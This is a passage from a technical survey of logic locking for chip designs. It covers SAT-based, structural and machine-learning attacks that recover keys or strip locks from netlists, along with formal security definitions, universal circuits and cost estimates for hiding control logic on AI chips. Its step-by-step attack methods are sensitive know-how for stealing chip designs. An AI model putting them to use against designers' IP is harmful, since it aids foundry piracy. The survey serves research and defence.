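*Removal of SAT-Hard Instances in Logic Obfuscation Through Inference of Functionality* (McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava, 2024) describes an attack that traces wires individually instead of solving for the whole order at once. Changing one input of the network changes exactly one output, which shows where that wire goes, so 65 queries of the network would reveal the routes of all 64 wires. An attacker cannot usually query the network directly inside a working chip, so they find chip inputs that change a single wire entering the network and infer from the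 chip's outputs which network output changed. A SAT-style attack then finds the remaining routes. The full method defeated Full-Lock on benchmark circuits.

InterLock, a successor to Full-Lock, moves some of the original circuit's gates into the switches, so an attacker has to find their positions as well as the order of the wires. McDaniel and colleagues prove that a version of their attack still needs only a polynomial number of queries of the network. By encoding the formulas better, researchers also solved in seconds Full-Lock circuits that had resisted 15 days of computation.

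A lock can be vulnerable to the SAT attack even if it uses a cipher that cryptographers have studied for decades. One scheme passes the key through the cipher AES and connects the output to XOR and XNOR key gates. Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, broke this scheme without breaking AES. The cipher's other input is fixed, so the correct key always produces the same 128-bit output. They removed the cipher from the netlist, treated those 128 bits as the key and ran the ordinary SAT attack.

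This gives a design thief the whole circuit. A foundry with finished chips would still have to supply a key that makes AES produce those bits, or physically force the bits onto the wires. Aksoy and colleagues describe using a solver to search for the AES key, but this requires recovering a cipher key from a known input and output, which AES is designed to prevent.

### Locks from 2025 and 2026

Aksoy and colleagues propose a replacement that connects a smaller cipher to TTLock and uses look-up tables to hide the connections. On one large benchmark, two earlier cipher-based locks produced circuits 11.6 and 59.8 times as large as theirs. Their design resisted the attacks they tried, but TTLock's low output corruption may still be a weakness. If a foundry could set the look-up tables so that the restore unit never acted, the circuit would be wrong only on the protected input pattern, even without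 the cipher key.

In *K-Gate Lock*, Lopez and Rezaei (2025) propose a lock whose key changes with the inputs. They report that existing attack tools fail because they look for one fixed key, and they estimate that an attacker would need up to 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ trials for m key bits and n inputs. This estimate assumes that an answer for one input reveals nothing about the keys for others. In their worked example, however, the two key bits for each locked gate depend only on that gate's two inputs. An attacker could therefore represent each gate's key bits as a table of eight unknown bits. The table stays the same for all inputs, so the SAT attack could search for it as it would for a fixed key.

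SCONE, a 2025 variant of SFLL, adds m inputs computed from the original n. Its designers argued that this raised the attacker's search from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possibilities. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues give a simple counterexample in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026). If three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ gain two more, x₁ XOR x₂ and x₂ XOR x₃, the five bits still take only eight combinations, because the first three determine the rest. When the chip contains the circuit that computes the extra inputs, the researchers can also recover that circuit's exact rules in polynomial time. They did so on every circuit they tested, including an ARM Cortex-M0. These results cancel SCONE's claimed gain over SFLL but do not by themselves reveal the key.

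STREAMLOCK masks a circuit's outputs with stream cipher bits that change every clock cycle. Wrong keys corrupt about half the output bits. Tambe, Lodge and colleagues found in *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) that an attacker can read the correct values from the wires just before the mask. They moved the masking inside the circuit, but circuits with many masked wires still exposed enough cipher bits for a solver to recover the key.

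One proposed defence against the SAT attack is to use at most seven different cipher bits per cycle, however wide the circuit is. With this limit, the solver ran out of time without finding the key. The tests covered three small benchmarks and a limited number of cycles, so a better solver or a longer run might still succeed.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard satisfiability is in the worst case. It concerns 3-SAT, in which each condition involves at most three variables, as in the gate conditions that the SAT attack uses. The hypothesis was that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) time. The new algorithms, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, run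 in

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

time. As n grows, the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis. But it still grows faster than n^0.99, or any other power of n below 1. The result is therefore consistent with an older and weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues recommend as a replacement. It rules out algorithms that run in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time on formulas of length L, for any constant ε > 0.

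The new algorithms do not speed up attacks on real chips. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best existing ones. Even with his improvements, the crossover comes at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions for formulas with as many conditions as variables. A circuit with a million gates produces a formula with a few million conditions, or roughly 2²².

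The refutation also does not change how many queries SARLock requires. Each answer from the unlocked chip rules out only one wrong key, so an attacker who relied on queries would need 2ⁿ − 1 answers to isolate the correct key, even with an instantaneous solver. The refutation matters more for locks that depend on slow solver calls, because their designers can no longer cite the hypothesis as evidence that solving time must grow exponentially. However, the hypothesis concerned only the worst case, so it never showed that the formulas from any particular lock were hard to solve.

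## Attacks that need only the design files

The SAT attack needs an unlocked chip, and a foundry making a design for the first time may not have one. But it has the layout file, so it can extract the locked netlist before it finishes the first wafer. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out that a designer may care most about protection during this first run. The literature calls attacks that use only the netlist "oracle-less".

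The EPIC paper argued that an attacker with only the locked netlist cannot check a candidate key, because the netlist could implement a different circuit under every key. In practice, the lock may look different from the logic around it, it may contain the key in another form, or the design software may have left traces that depend on the key.

### Cutting out the lock

Anti-SAT and SARLock keep the original circuit intact and add a block that flips one of its wires on rare inputs. An attacker can find this block by estimating how often each wire in the netlist carries a 1 when the inputs are random. The probability for an AND gate's output is the product of its inputs' probabilities, and for an inverter's output it is 1 minus the input's probability. A two-input AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, but a 64-input AND gate does so only once in 2⁶⁴ inputs.

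Anti-SAT's flip signal comes from an AND gate with one input that is almost always 0 and another that is almost always 1. Few wires in ordinary logic are this skewed. The signal probability skew attack calculates each wire's probability of being 1 and picks out the wires with extreme values. Li, Zhao and colleagues note in *ObfusLock* that this simple calculation can be badly wrong when a gate's inputs depend on the same earlier wires, but the attacker only needs a short list of candidates.

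The flip signal is always 0 under the correct key. In a removal attack, the attacker replaces it with a constant 0 and deletes the rest of the block, which leaves the original circuit. This unlocked netlist is all a design thief needs. But the attack doesn't reveal the key, so a foundry would have to change the masks before it could make working chips. An overproducing foundry has little reason to do so, because these two locks barely affect a chip with a wrong key.

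SFLL is harder to remove because the designer has also altered the original circuit. Deleting the restore unit leaves a circuit that gives wrong outputs for the protected inputs, so the attacker must also find where the alteration enters the circuit. Li and colleagues describe an attack called Valkyrie that disables two wires at a time and checks whether the result matches an unlocked chip.

Li and colleagues propose a lock called ObfusLock that leaves no such wire to find. They build the locking logic from wires already in the original circuit, then rewrite the two together until no single wire carries the alteration. They report an average overhead below 5%, but concede that nobody can test every possible structural analysis. Like other SAT-resistant locks, ObfusLock corrupts few outputs. In a version that takes on the order of a trillion queries to break, a wrong key produces incorrect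 output for only about two inputs in a trillion.

### Reading the key from the protected pattern

A TTLock circuit must recognise its protected input pattern, which is also the key, so the netlist in effect contains the key. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) presents the FALL attacks, which are designed to recover it.

Their example has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and the key 1001. The designer adds a gate that detects this pattern:

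F = a AND (NOT b) AND (NOT c) AND d.

Anyone who found F could read the key from the positions of the inverters. Design software hides F by merging and rearranging gates, so the attack looks for a wire that behaves like F:

1. It collects wires that depend on one key input and one ordinary input, and uses a SAT solver to check which of them act as XOR or XNOR gates. These are the restore unit's comparators, and they show which key bit belongs to which input.
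2. It lists the wires that depend on exactly those ordinary inputs and on no key input. One of them should be F.
3. For each candidate, it checks the effect of raising one input from 0 to 1. Raising a or d can turn F on but never off, so their key bits are 1. Raising b or c can turn F off but never on, so their key bits are 0.
4. The solver confirms that the candidate detects the pattern 1001 and nothing else.

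SFLL-HD protects every input that differs from the key in exactly h bits, so the third step has to change. With h = 1 and the same key, the protected inputs are 0001, 1101, 1011 and 1000. The first two differ from each other in a and b. Each differs from the key in only one bit, which must be a or b, so their shared values c = 0 and d = 1 match the key. The last two give a = 1 and b = 0 in the same way.

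Sirone and Subramanyan locked 20 benchmark circuits at four settings of h, with keys of up to 64 bits, and broke 65 of the 80 locked circuits. For 58 of them, the analysis left a single candidate key, so the attack needed no unlocked chip. For the other seven, it left up to 36 candidates. To choose among these, the attacker needs an unlocked chip but very few queries. In TTLock, one query at the protected input is enough, and the attacker can already guess that input from the analysis.

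The attack broke all 40 circuits in which h was an eighth or a quarter of the key length, and 18 of the 20 locked with TTLock. In the two exceptions, the design software had completely merged F with the rest of the circuit, but both had ten-bit keys and the plain SAT attack broke them. The other 13 failures came when h was a third of the key length and the attack reached its 1,000-second limit. With h at a third of a 64-bit key, the formula in the previous section gives only about 8 bits of resistance to the SAT attack, although slow solver calls may still delay that attack.

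An overproducing foundry can use a recovered key directly in chips made from the existing masks, unless each chip also requires its own chip key. Other locks have the same flaw. SARLock's mask block must also detect the correct key, and Aksoy and colleagues search for traces of the key in that block and in the altered circuits of TTLock-style schemes. The FALL attacks did not cover SFLL-fault, a variant that removes logic instead of adding a pattern detector.

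### Traces left by design software

Ordinary key gates contain no protected pattern, but they can still leak information about the key. Designers usually optimise a netlist with software before adding the key gates. El Massad and colleagues realised that the optimised netlist therefore reflects the intended function. If an attacker applies a wrong key and optimises the resulting function again, the software may produce a very different circuit.

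In their example, the designer locks a small circuit with the key 10. Under the key 00, the locked netlist would compute A AND B, which the software builds from one NAND gate and one inverter. Locking adds only XOR or XNOR gates, so the two NOR gates in the locked netlist must come from the original circuit. That circuit therefore cannot have been A AND B, and 00 is wrong. Similar reasoning rules out 01 and 11.

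For longer keys, the attack starts from a random guess, optimises the circuit that this key would produce and compares it with the locked netlist. The measure of difference is

D = Σ (nᵢ − mᵢ)²,

where nᵢ and mᵢ are the numbers of gates of type i in the two netlists. The attack tries flipping each key bit, keeps the change that lowers D most and repeats until no flip helps. It then restarts from other random keys.

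Over eight benchmarks locked with EPIC, El Massad and colleagues recovered an average of 21 to 24 bits of a 32-bit key and 42 to 47 bits of a 64-bit key, where random guessing would average 16 and 32. Strong logic locking resisted the attack no better. These results refute the claim that the netlist reveals nothing about the key, but the recovered bits are not enough to unlock a chip. Even an attacker who knew that exactly 17 of 64 bits were wrong, but not which ones, would have about 10¹⁵ combinations to try.

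SCOPE, a later attack, tests key bits one at a time. It runs the design software with the bit fixed at 0, then at 1, and compares the area and power of the two circuits. Suppose the bit controls a multiplexer that selects between a true wire and a decoy. With the wrong value, the gates behind the true wire may no longer affect any output, so the software deletes them. An unusually small circuit therefore suggests that the bit's value is wrong.

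### What a graph network sees

Machine learning can detect subtler traces. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021) describes how early attacks inferred key bits despite the inverters that disguise XOR and XNOR key gates. Design software moves these inverters in predictable ways, so an attacker can lock other circuits with known keys, run the same software on them and train a model to recognise the patterns that go with each key bit.

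Many of these attacks use a graph neural network, a model that works on points joined by lines, which here are gates joined by wires. Each gate starts with a list of numbers that describe properties such as its type. In each round, the network combines every gate's list with those of its neighbours, so after three rounds a gate's list reflects everything within three wires of it.

*Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) explains how their attack OMLA applies this to XOR and XNOR locks. OMLA extracts the part of the netlist around each key gate. A graph neural network takes in each gate's type, whether it connects to the circuit's inputs or outputs, and its distance from the key gate. It then predicts whether the key bit is 0 or 1. The original paper, *OMLA*, reports that the attack predicted up to 97.22% of key bits correctly on standard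 benchmarks.

Multiplexers were supposed to stop such attacks, because the same gate can need either key bit. In a scheme called D-MUX, the designer also arranges them so that a wrong key never disconnects any logic, which defeats SCOPE. Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *MuxLink*, confirmed that SCOPE and a related attack scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. They then broke it by asking which wires were likely to exist:

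1. The attacker follows the key inputs to find the multiplexers and deletes them from the graph.
2. The network trains on up to 100,000 pairs of gates from the rest of the same netlist, half of them joined by a wire and half not.
3. For each deleted multiplexer, the network scores the two possible connections between 0 and 1.
4. The attacker takes the connection with the higher score, or leaves the bit undecided if the scores are too close.

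MuxLink works because chip designs repeat the same arrangements of gates, so the untouched part of a circuit shows what the hidden part probably looks like. It recovered an average of 96.87% of the key bits in D-MUX and a similar lock, and 100% in some circuits. It did better on larger circuits, where the lock changes a smaller share of the design.

A graph network can also find a lock so that an attacker can remove it without an unlocked chip. The one described in *GNNUnlock* (2020) labels each gate as part of the lock or the original circuit. It targets SAT-resistant locks, whose added blocks can be separated from the original circuit. Ordinary key gates are spread throughout the logic, and an attacker who deleted them without knowing the key bits would not know which ones to replace with an inverter.

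### What a nearly complete key is worth

*LIPSTICK* (2024) points out that papers on learning attacks usually report the share of key bits guessed correctly. That share can be misleading. If an attack gets 97% of a 64-bit key right, about two bits are wrong, and there are only 2,016 pairs of bits to try flipping. At the same accuracy, a 256-bit key has about eight wrong bits, which could be in any of 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations of positions.

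The attacker also has to recognise the right key. A foundry may not need an unlocked chip for this if it has test inputs and their correct outputs, as in the earlier factory-test attack. It may also know the product well enough to tell whether a processor is running a program properly. MuxLink narrows the search by marking low-confidence key bits. At its strictest setting, it predicted only about 30% of the bits in the tests, but all of those predictions were correct.

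With the keys that MuxLink recovered, the smaller D-MUX benchmarks had on average 3.39% of their output bits wrong. A design thief could still learn a great deal from such a circuit, but a processor with this error rate would probably be useless.

### Learning-resistant locks

Defenders have tried to keep the netlist from revealing the key. *UNSAIL* (2020) describes a lock that adds identical-looking key gates with different key bits, so that a model trained on them makes wrong predictions. The lock relies on design software to create the lookalikes. Truly random logic locking instead chooses at random whether to replace an existing inverter with a key gate or to add a key gate, with or without an inverter after it. Alrahis and colleagues note that this reduces to ordinary XOR locking in a circuit that contains only AND gates, because such a circuit has no inverters of its own.

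After MuxLink, researchers looked for better decoys. *Similarity-Based Logic Locking Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2023) proposes placing multiplexers between wires with very similar surroundings and functions, so that both connections look equally plausible. *DECOR* describes a randomised addition to existing locks that weakens the link between the key and the circuit's structure. Both papers report reducing the accuracy of existing attacks to about 50%.

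A score of 50% shows only that the tested attacks fail. D-MUX also scored 50% until the MuxLink attack used a different clue. Repairs to SAT-resistant locks have the same problem. Saha and colleagues, who broke SCONE, suggest computing its extra inputs with AND gates as well as XOR gates. Their version withstood every structural attack they tried on 13 benchmarks and a Cortex-M0 processor, but they acknowledge that this is not a complete proof.

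### Encrypting the logic itself

Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, argue that key gates fail because designers add them to a finished circuit as an afterthought. Their alternative, published in December 2025, uses a cipher to scramble the gates:

1. Software rewrites the circuit using only NAND and NOR gates, which are AND and OR gates followed by inverters.
2. It writes each gate as one bit, for example 0 for NAND and 1 for NOR, in a random order.
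3. It encrypts the bits with AES and turns the result back into gates. If 001 becomes 101, the gates NAND, NAND, NOR become NOR, NAND, NOR. The wiring stays the same.
4. It builds a correction circuit whose outputs, XORed with those of the scrambled circuit, give the original outputs.
5. It randomly inverts some outputs of both circuits and adds multiplexers, controlled by the key, that can undo the inversions.

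The designer can throw away the AES key, because the chip never decrypts anything. The locking key has two bits for each output of the circuit.

Karn and colleagues tested the scheme on 13 benchmarks, the largest with about 10,700 gates. OMLA scored around 50% or lower. MuxLink was often close to 50%, but reached about 70% on some larger circuits when the researchers gave it separate access to the scrambled and correction circuits. SCOPE stayed below 50% even with many resynthesised versions to compare, partly because undecided bits count against it. The scheme had lower area and power overheads than the three rival locks it was compared with.

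However, the scheme's equations imply a serious weakness that these scores do not measure. The scrambled circuit's contribution cancels out in the final XOR, whatever the key. What remains for each output is

output = original output XOR s,

where s is 0 or 1 and depends only on that output's two key bits. A wrong key therefore leaves each output either always right or always inverted, like the useless key 01 in the earlier two-bit example. One input with known correct outputs reveals s for every output at once. For the benchmark c7552, which has a 214-bit key, a single line from the factory test program could be enough. Karn and colleagues leave attackers with an unlocked chip to future work, but a foundry might not even need one.

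### Language models as attackers and designers

Defenders have begun to use language models to build and test locks. Researchers rarely publish the code for their locks, so their results are hard to check. In *LockForge*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2025) used several cooperating models to turn published descriptions of ten well-known locks into tested code, and found the task difficult even for leading models. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes Hector, a system in which a model proposes a lock, checks that the correct key preserves the circuit's function, runs the SAT attack and revises the design.

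Language models can also guess keys. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (November 2026) reports that a GPT model given only the netlist of a benchmark with a 16-bit lock found the correct key in 9 of 10 replies. A random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. On six publicly available locks, the model found the key in 39 of 60 replies when given the netlist, and in 30 of 60 when given a version that other agents had rewritten as readable hardware code.

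These tests used short keys or public examples, some of which the model may have seen in training, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a large commercial design. The experimenters could also check each answer against the original circuit. A foundry without an unlocked chip or correct test outputs could only query the model repeatedly and see whether it kept returning the same key.

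## What can be proved about a lock

When Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues introduced SFLL in 2017, they called it provably secure. Chhotaray and Shrimpton, in *Hardening Circuit-Design IP Against Reverse-Engineering Attacks*, point out that the claim rested on resistance to three known attacks: the SAT attack, sensitisation and removal of the lock. Proofs of resistance to those three could not rule out a different attack, FALL, which reads the key from the protected pattern.

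Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining what an attacker must not achieve, then proving that no attacker with certain resources can achieve it, whatever method they use. *Locked Circuit Indistinguishability* (2022) applies this approach to locking and argues that a proof of security against the SAT attack alone is not a meaningful guarantee.

### Why "SAT attack resilience" fails as a definition

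Yasin and colleagues defined security against attackers who run SAT attacks, but Beerel and colleagues object that nobody has specified which attackers those are. If they are all efficient algorithms with a perfect SAT solver, they are stronger than the attackers cryptographers normally consider. If they are some weaker group, the definition may leave out practical attacks.

The natural repair is to cover every attacker. Suppose an attacker makes q queries to an unlocked chip and then outputs a circuit. The generalised definition requires that, for every original circuit C and every attacker with limited time,

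Pr[the attacker's circuit computes C] ≤ q / 2^λ,

where λ is the claimed security level in bits. No lock can satisfy this. Consider an attacker who ignores the locked netlist and always outputs y = (a AND b) OR c. If that happens to be the original circuit, the attacker succeeds with probability 1, however good the lock is. In the same way, no PIN is safe from every possible guesser, because one of them always types the right number.

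In a workable definition of security, the random choice must come after the attacker's method is fixed, so that the method cannot already contain the answer. Beerel and colleagues examine a 2020 definition by Di Crescenzo and colleagues that compares the attacker with a rival who never sees the locked netlist. The definition lets the rival depend on the circuit, so the rival can have a copy of it built in. As a result, a locking scheme counts as secure even if it gives the foundry the original circuit unchanged.

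### Two definitions that work

Beerel and colleagues start by asking the designer to state what the lock may reveal, such as the number of gates. They call this the leakage, written here as leak(C). Their stronger definition, indistinguishability, takes the form of a game:

1. Take any two circuits, C₀ and C₁, with the same leakage. The attacker knows both completely.
2. The designer tosses a coin to choose b, which is 0 or 1, and locks C_b.
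3. The attacker studies the locked circuit and guesses b.

The lock is secure if every attacker who runs for at most time t has

Pr[guess = b] ≤ 1/2 + δ,

where δ is a very small number. SARLock fails this test if the leakage is only the circuit's size, because the original circuit is still intact in the netlist.

The attacker in this game has no unlocked chip. If they had one, they could run it on an input where C₀ and C₁ differ and learn b immediately.

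Their other definition, simulation security, does allow an unlocked chip. It compares an attacker A, who has the locked circuit L, with a simulator S, who does not. Both can query the chip and both know the leakage. Each answers a yes-or-no question about the original circuit, with 1 for yes. The lock is secure if a single simulator works for all circuits and all attackers within the limits on time and queries, so that

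|Pr[A(L, leak(C)) = 1] − Pr[S(leak(C)) = 1]| ≤ δ.

In other words, the locked netlist reveals nothing that the attacker could not learn from the leakage and the chip's answers.

Beerel and colleagues prove that every lock with indistinguishability also has simulation security, but a lock can have simulation security without indistinguishability. For example, a lock could expose the circuit's output for the all-zeros input. Someone with an unlocked chip can look up that output anyway, so simulation security may still hold. But a foundry on its first production run, with no unlocked chip, would learn something new.

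### From one block to the whole chip

Under older definitions, an attack usually succeeds only if it reconstructs the whole locked function. Beerel and colleagues show why this standard is too weak for a block inside a larger chip. Suppose a designer locks one of a block's two independent halves and leaves the other readable. An attacker cannot reconstruct the whole block, so the lock counts as secure. But if the rest of the chip ignores the locked half, the attacker already has the only part of the block that the chip uses.

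Both new definitions rule this out because they forbid the lock from revealing anything beyond the leakage. A designer can therefore lock one block, leave the surrounding logic public and keep the guarantee for that block. The guarantee does not cover what the surrounding logic reveals about the block. For example, if the block sits between a command queue and an array of multipliers, the foundry can guess much of its function from the wiring.

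The definitions apply only to combinational logic. For a sequential circuit, *Logic Locking - Connecting Theory and Practice* (Masserova, Garg and colleagues, 2022) suggests splitting the circuit into combinational blocks with memory between them and locking each block separately.

### A circuit whose key is its program

A universal circuit can meet both definitions. It can imitate any circuit up to a certain size, and its key is a description of the circuit to imitate:

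U(C, X) = C(X).

The earlier example, y = (a AND b) OR c, has two gates. A small universal circuit for it needs two look-up tables, each with four key bits, and multiplexers that choose what each table receives. Two key bits select each input: 00 for a, 01 for b, 10 for c and, for the second table only, 11 for the first table's output. The key then has 16 bits:

| Part of the circuit | Key bits | Meaning |
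|---|---|---|
| Inputs of table 1 | 00, 01 | a and b |
| Contents of table 1 | 0001 | AND |
| Inputs of table 2 | 11, 10 | Output of table 1, and c |
| Contents of table 2 | 0111 | OR |

Changing the last four bits to 0110 turns the circuit into (a AND b) XOR c. The foundry makes the same chip in both cases.

In the indistinguishability game, the locked netlist is identical for C₀ and C₁, so the attacker's chance of guessing b is exactly 1/2. This holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing time.

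A universal circuit gives little protection, though, if the foundry already knows what the hidden block should do. The foundry can write its own program for the same function instead of recovering the designer's key. Hiding a standard multiplier this way would be almost pointless. The designer could make the chip reject programs without a valid signature, as EPIC does with its chip keys, but then the protection comes from the activation circuitry.

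### How large a universal circuit has to be

In the simple design above, every gate can choose from every input and every earlier gate, so the multiplexers grow roughly with the square of the circuit's size. Leslie Valiant found a much smaller design in 1976. He connected the gates through a network of switches and built each network from two of about half the size, plus a few extra switches per gate. To imitate s gates, his circuit needs on the order of

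s log s

gates, and no universal circuit can grow more slowly. Ignoring constant factors, and taking logarithms to base 2, 1,000 gates become about 10,000 and a million become about 20 million. The constants matter too. Masserova and colleagues put the cost of a gate that can perform any two-input function at nine ordinary gates, and that of a switch at up to four.

The key grows at the same rate. There are at least sˢ different circuits with s gates, so a key that can select any of them needs at least s log₂ s bits. For 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, that is 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes.

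Beerel and colleagues prove that a lock with a shorter key has to rely on cryptography. If the key is γ bits too short, the locked circuit can be made to match at most a fraction 2^−γ of all circuits of that size. The netlist therefore rules out most candidates, and an attacker with unlimited time could work out which, so only the difficulty of the computation can stop them. The researchers make this precise by showing that any such lock that satisfies indistinguishability and leaks only size can be turned into a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

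A designer who accepts such an assumption can still use a short key. Masserova and colleagues suggest encrypting the universal circuit's program with AES and building the encrypted program into the chip. The AES key, perhaps 128 bits long, then serves as the locking key. An attacker who cut out the cipher would still have to work out the entire program, whereas the AES lock that Aksoy and colleagues broke left only 128 unknown bits. The method shortens the key but doesn't shrink the universal circuit, and it adds decryption circuitry.

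*Locked Circuit Indistinguishability* describes a provably secure lock built on the SFLL framework. The lock relies on an indistinguishability obfuscator, a cryptographic tool that rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions was the original. Beerel and colleagues found no such assumption behind any of the published locks they reviewed, which suggests that those locks do not satisfy indistinguishability.

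### What no lock can hide

Even a perfect lock cannot stop an attacker from learning a function by watching an unlocked chip. *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking* (Shamsi, Pan and Jin, 2019) uses results from learning theory to show that, for large classes of circuits, no lock can make it exponentially hard for an attacker with such a chip to obtain a good approximation of the function.

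Shamsi and Jin (2021), in *In Praise of Exact-Functional-Secrecy in Circuit Locking*, describe a circuit that outputs 1 on only 1% of its inputs. Without looking at the locked netlist, an attacker can try a few inputs, see mostly 0s and build a circuit that always outputs 0. That circuit is correct on 99% of inputs.

Less obvious functions are learnable too. Chhotaray and Shrimpton list those with few possible inputs, those that a short series of yes-or-no tests can compute, and those with a sparse Fourier spectrum. Any function with one output bit can be written as a weighted sum of XORs of its inputs, and the weights make up its Fourier spectrum. If only a few weights are large, an attacker can estimate them from the chip's outputs and ignore the rest.

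Many of the circuits used to test locks may be of this kind. Chhotaray, Labowski and Shrimpton (2026), in *Bad Benchmarks and a Fourier-Analytic Framework*, found that most circuits in two standard collections, ISCAS'85 and MCNC, are fundamentally unhideable. ISCAS'85 includes c432, c880 and other circuits from the earlier experiments. An attack on one of them may therefore succeed as much because of the circuit as because of the lock. Newer benchmarks resisted the analysis better.

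Two weaker goals remain possible despite the impossibility result. One is to stop the attacker from learning the function exactly. Chhotaray and Shrimpton's own lock, OneChaff, provably does this for suitable functions with one output bit. The foundry receives a decoy that differs from the true function on some randomly chosen inputs, and the key fills a table that corrects the output on those inputs. But a practical table can cover only a tiny share of the inputs, so the decoy is correct on almost all of them. An overproducing foundry could therefore sell the decoy uncorrected, as it could sell a chip locked with SARLock.

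The other goal is to ensure that an attacker can learn nothing from the netlist beyond what the chip's outputs reveal. Universal circuits achieve this, but how useful it is depends on the hidden function. Control logic is a better candidate for hiding than arithmetic because errors in it do more damage, provided that its function is hard to learn exactly.

### Measured costs

Abideen, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of Universal Circuits as a Mechanism for Hardware Obfuscation*, locked nine small designs with universal circuits and used commercial software to estimate their size in a 65-nanometre process. CMP, the largest, combines several standard benchmarks. Four of the results are:

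| Circuit | Original area (µm²) | Locked area (µm²) | Key bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| s27 | 46 | 2,071 | 244 |
| s298 | 266 | 42,107 | 4,529 |
| s526 | 440 | 73,435 | 7,831 |
| CMP | 4,187 | 927,558 | 79,966 |

The two areas are not directly comparable because the researchers unrolled the locked circuits over ten clock cycles to suit the attack programs. Dividing the locked areas by ten gives roughly 5 to 23 times the original area across the nine designs. This estimate excludes the memory that holds the key.

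Abideen and colleagues then ran the SAT attack and five related attacks, with a limit of 48 hours. The attacks broke only s27, which has eight cells, in about two minutes. Two attacks returned partial keys for the other circuits, with about half the bits right, no better than guessing. That score is weak evidence that the attacks failed, because many keys can produce the same function. In the 16-bit example, swapping the two inputs of the AND table changes the key but not the circuit's function.

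The smaller circuits are also less protected than the 48-hour failures suggest. Counting its flip-flops, s298 has 17 inputs, so its truth table has 131,072 rows. At the earlier rate of 100,000 queries a second, an attacker with scan access could read the table in 1.3 seconds. They would then need to design a circuit that has the same table and fits inside the universal one, which is an ordinary task. Besides s298 and s27, five of the nine circuits have 24 inputs or fewer, and each of their tables could be read in less than three minutes. CMP is safe from this method because it has 191 inputs.

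### Hiding only part of a design

Designers can reduce the overhead through what researchers call redaction, which hides only the sensitive part of a chip in an embedded FPGA, a block of reconfigurable logic built into an otherwise fixed chip. They load the block's configuration after manufacture, so the foundry never sees it. FPGAs also have mature design software, with no comparable tools for universal circuits.

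An embedded FPGA is not necessarily a universal circuit. Masserova and colleagues point out that an FPGA with s logic blocks contains only on the order of s gates, fewer than the s log s that a universal circuit needs. Some circuits with s gates will not fit, so the proof for universal circuits does not apply. The main limit is wiring, because each channel between the blocks holds a fixed number of wires.

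They designed a layout that is provably universal. For n inputs and s gates, it needs about

(n + s)² / w

logic blocks, where w is at most half the number of wires in a channel. With 1,000 inputs and gates in total and 20 wires per channel, that comes to 100,000 blocks. In simulations it used less energy for a given speed than a directly built version of Valiant's circuit, and the advantage grew with circuit size. But the layout's quadratic growth makes it impractical for large blocks.

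Ordinary redaction has less overhead but no such proof, and Abideen and colleagues cite several recent attacks on it. Shamsi and Datta tried to make the hidden parts smaller. In *TIPLock*, they report area savings of 50% to 70% with look-up tables that receive their contents through their normal inputs. *Resolving the Trilemma in Logic Encryption* (Zhou, Rezaei and Shen, 2019) describes a general conflict among robustness to query attacks, resistance to structural analysis and efficiency.

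### What hiding a control block would cost an AI chip

The measurements on CMP allow a rough estimate for larger blocks. CMP's ten unrolled copies contain 4,860 logic cells, and locking increased this to about 212,500. The estimate assumes that the number of locked cells grows with block size s either as s log s, as in Valiant's design, or as s², as in the provable FPGA layout. It also assumes that each locked cell takes 12 transistors and that the AI chip has 80 billion.

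| Gates hidden | Share of chip, s log s growth | Share of chip, s² growth | Key size, s log s growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.007% | 0.01% | 22 kB |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 1.4% | 280 kB |
| 1 million | 1.1% | 135% | 3.3 MB |

The logic to be hidden is about 9 times as large in CMP as in s526, and the locked circuit is about 15 times as large, which is closer to s log s growth. But these circuits are small, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond their sizes.

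Hiding a block of up to 100,000 gates, such as a start-up controller or one scheduler, would therefore add little to the chip's area. Hiding all the control logic would be impractical. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimated that control units make up 1% of a processor. At that share, the chip's control logic would contain about 200 million gates of four transistors each, and even with s log s growth, the locked version would be about three times as large as the entire chip.

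Arithmetic arrays are worse candidates. If they filled a third of the chip and grew 20-fold, the chip would become about seven times as large. It would also be slower and use more power. Masserova and colleagues cite older measurements in which FPGAs ran three to four times slower than fixed circuits and used about 14 times the power. A hidden control block would have the same problems on a smaller scale, so the designer should choose one that does not limit the chip's clock speed.

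To be a good lock, a small block must do something that the chip cannot work without and that outsiders would struggle to reproduce, however low its cost. A foundry that understood the surrounding logic could try to write a replacement program, which might take its engineers only weeks if the block were a simple start-up controller.

### What the theorems leave out

All these guarantees apply to an attacker who reads the netlist and, at most, queries an unlocked chip. Beerel and colleagues assume that the foundry builds the chip exactly as designed and never looks inside a working one. They treat probing as a separate problem that designers can solve with additional measures, as they do for encryption hardware.

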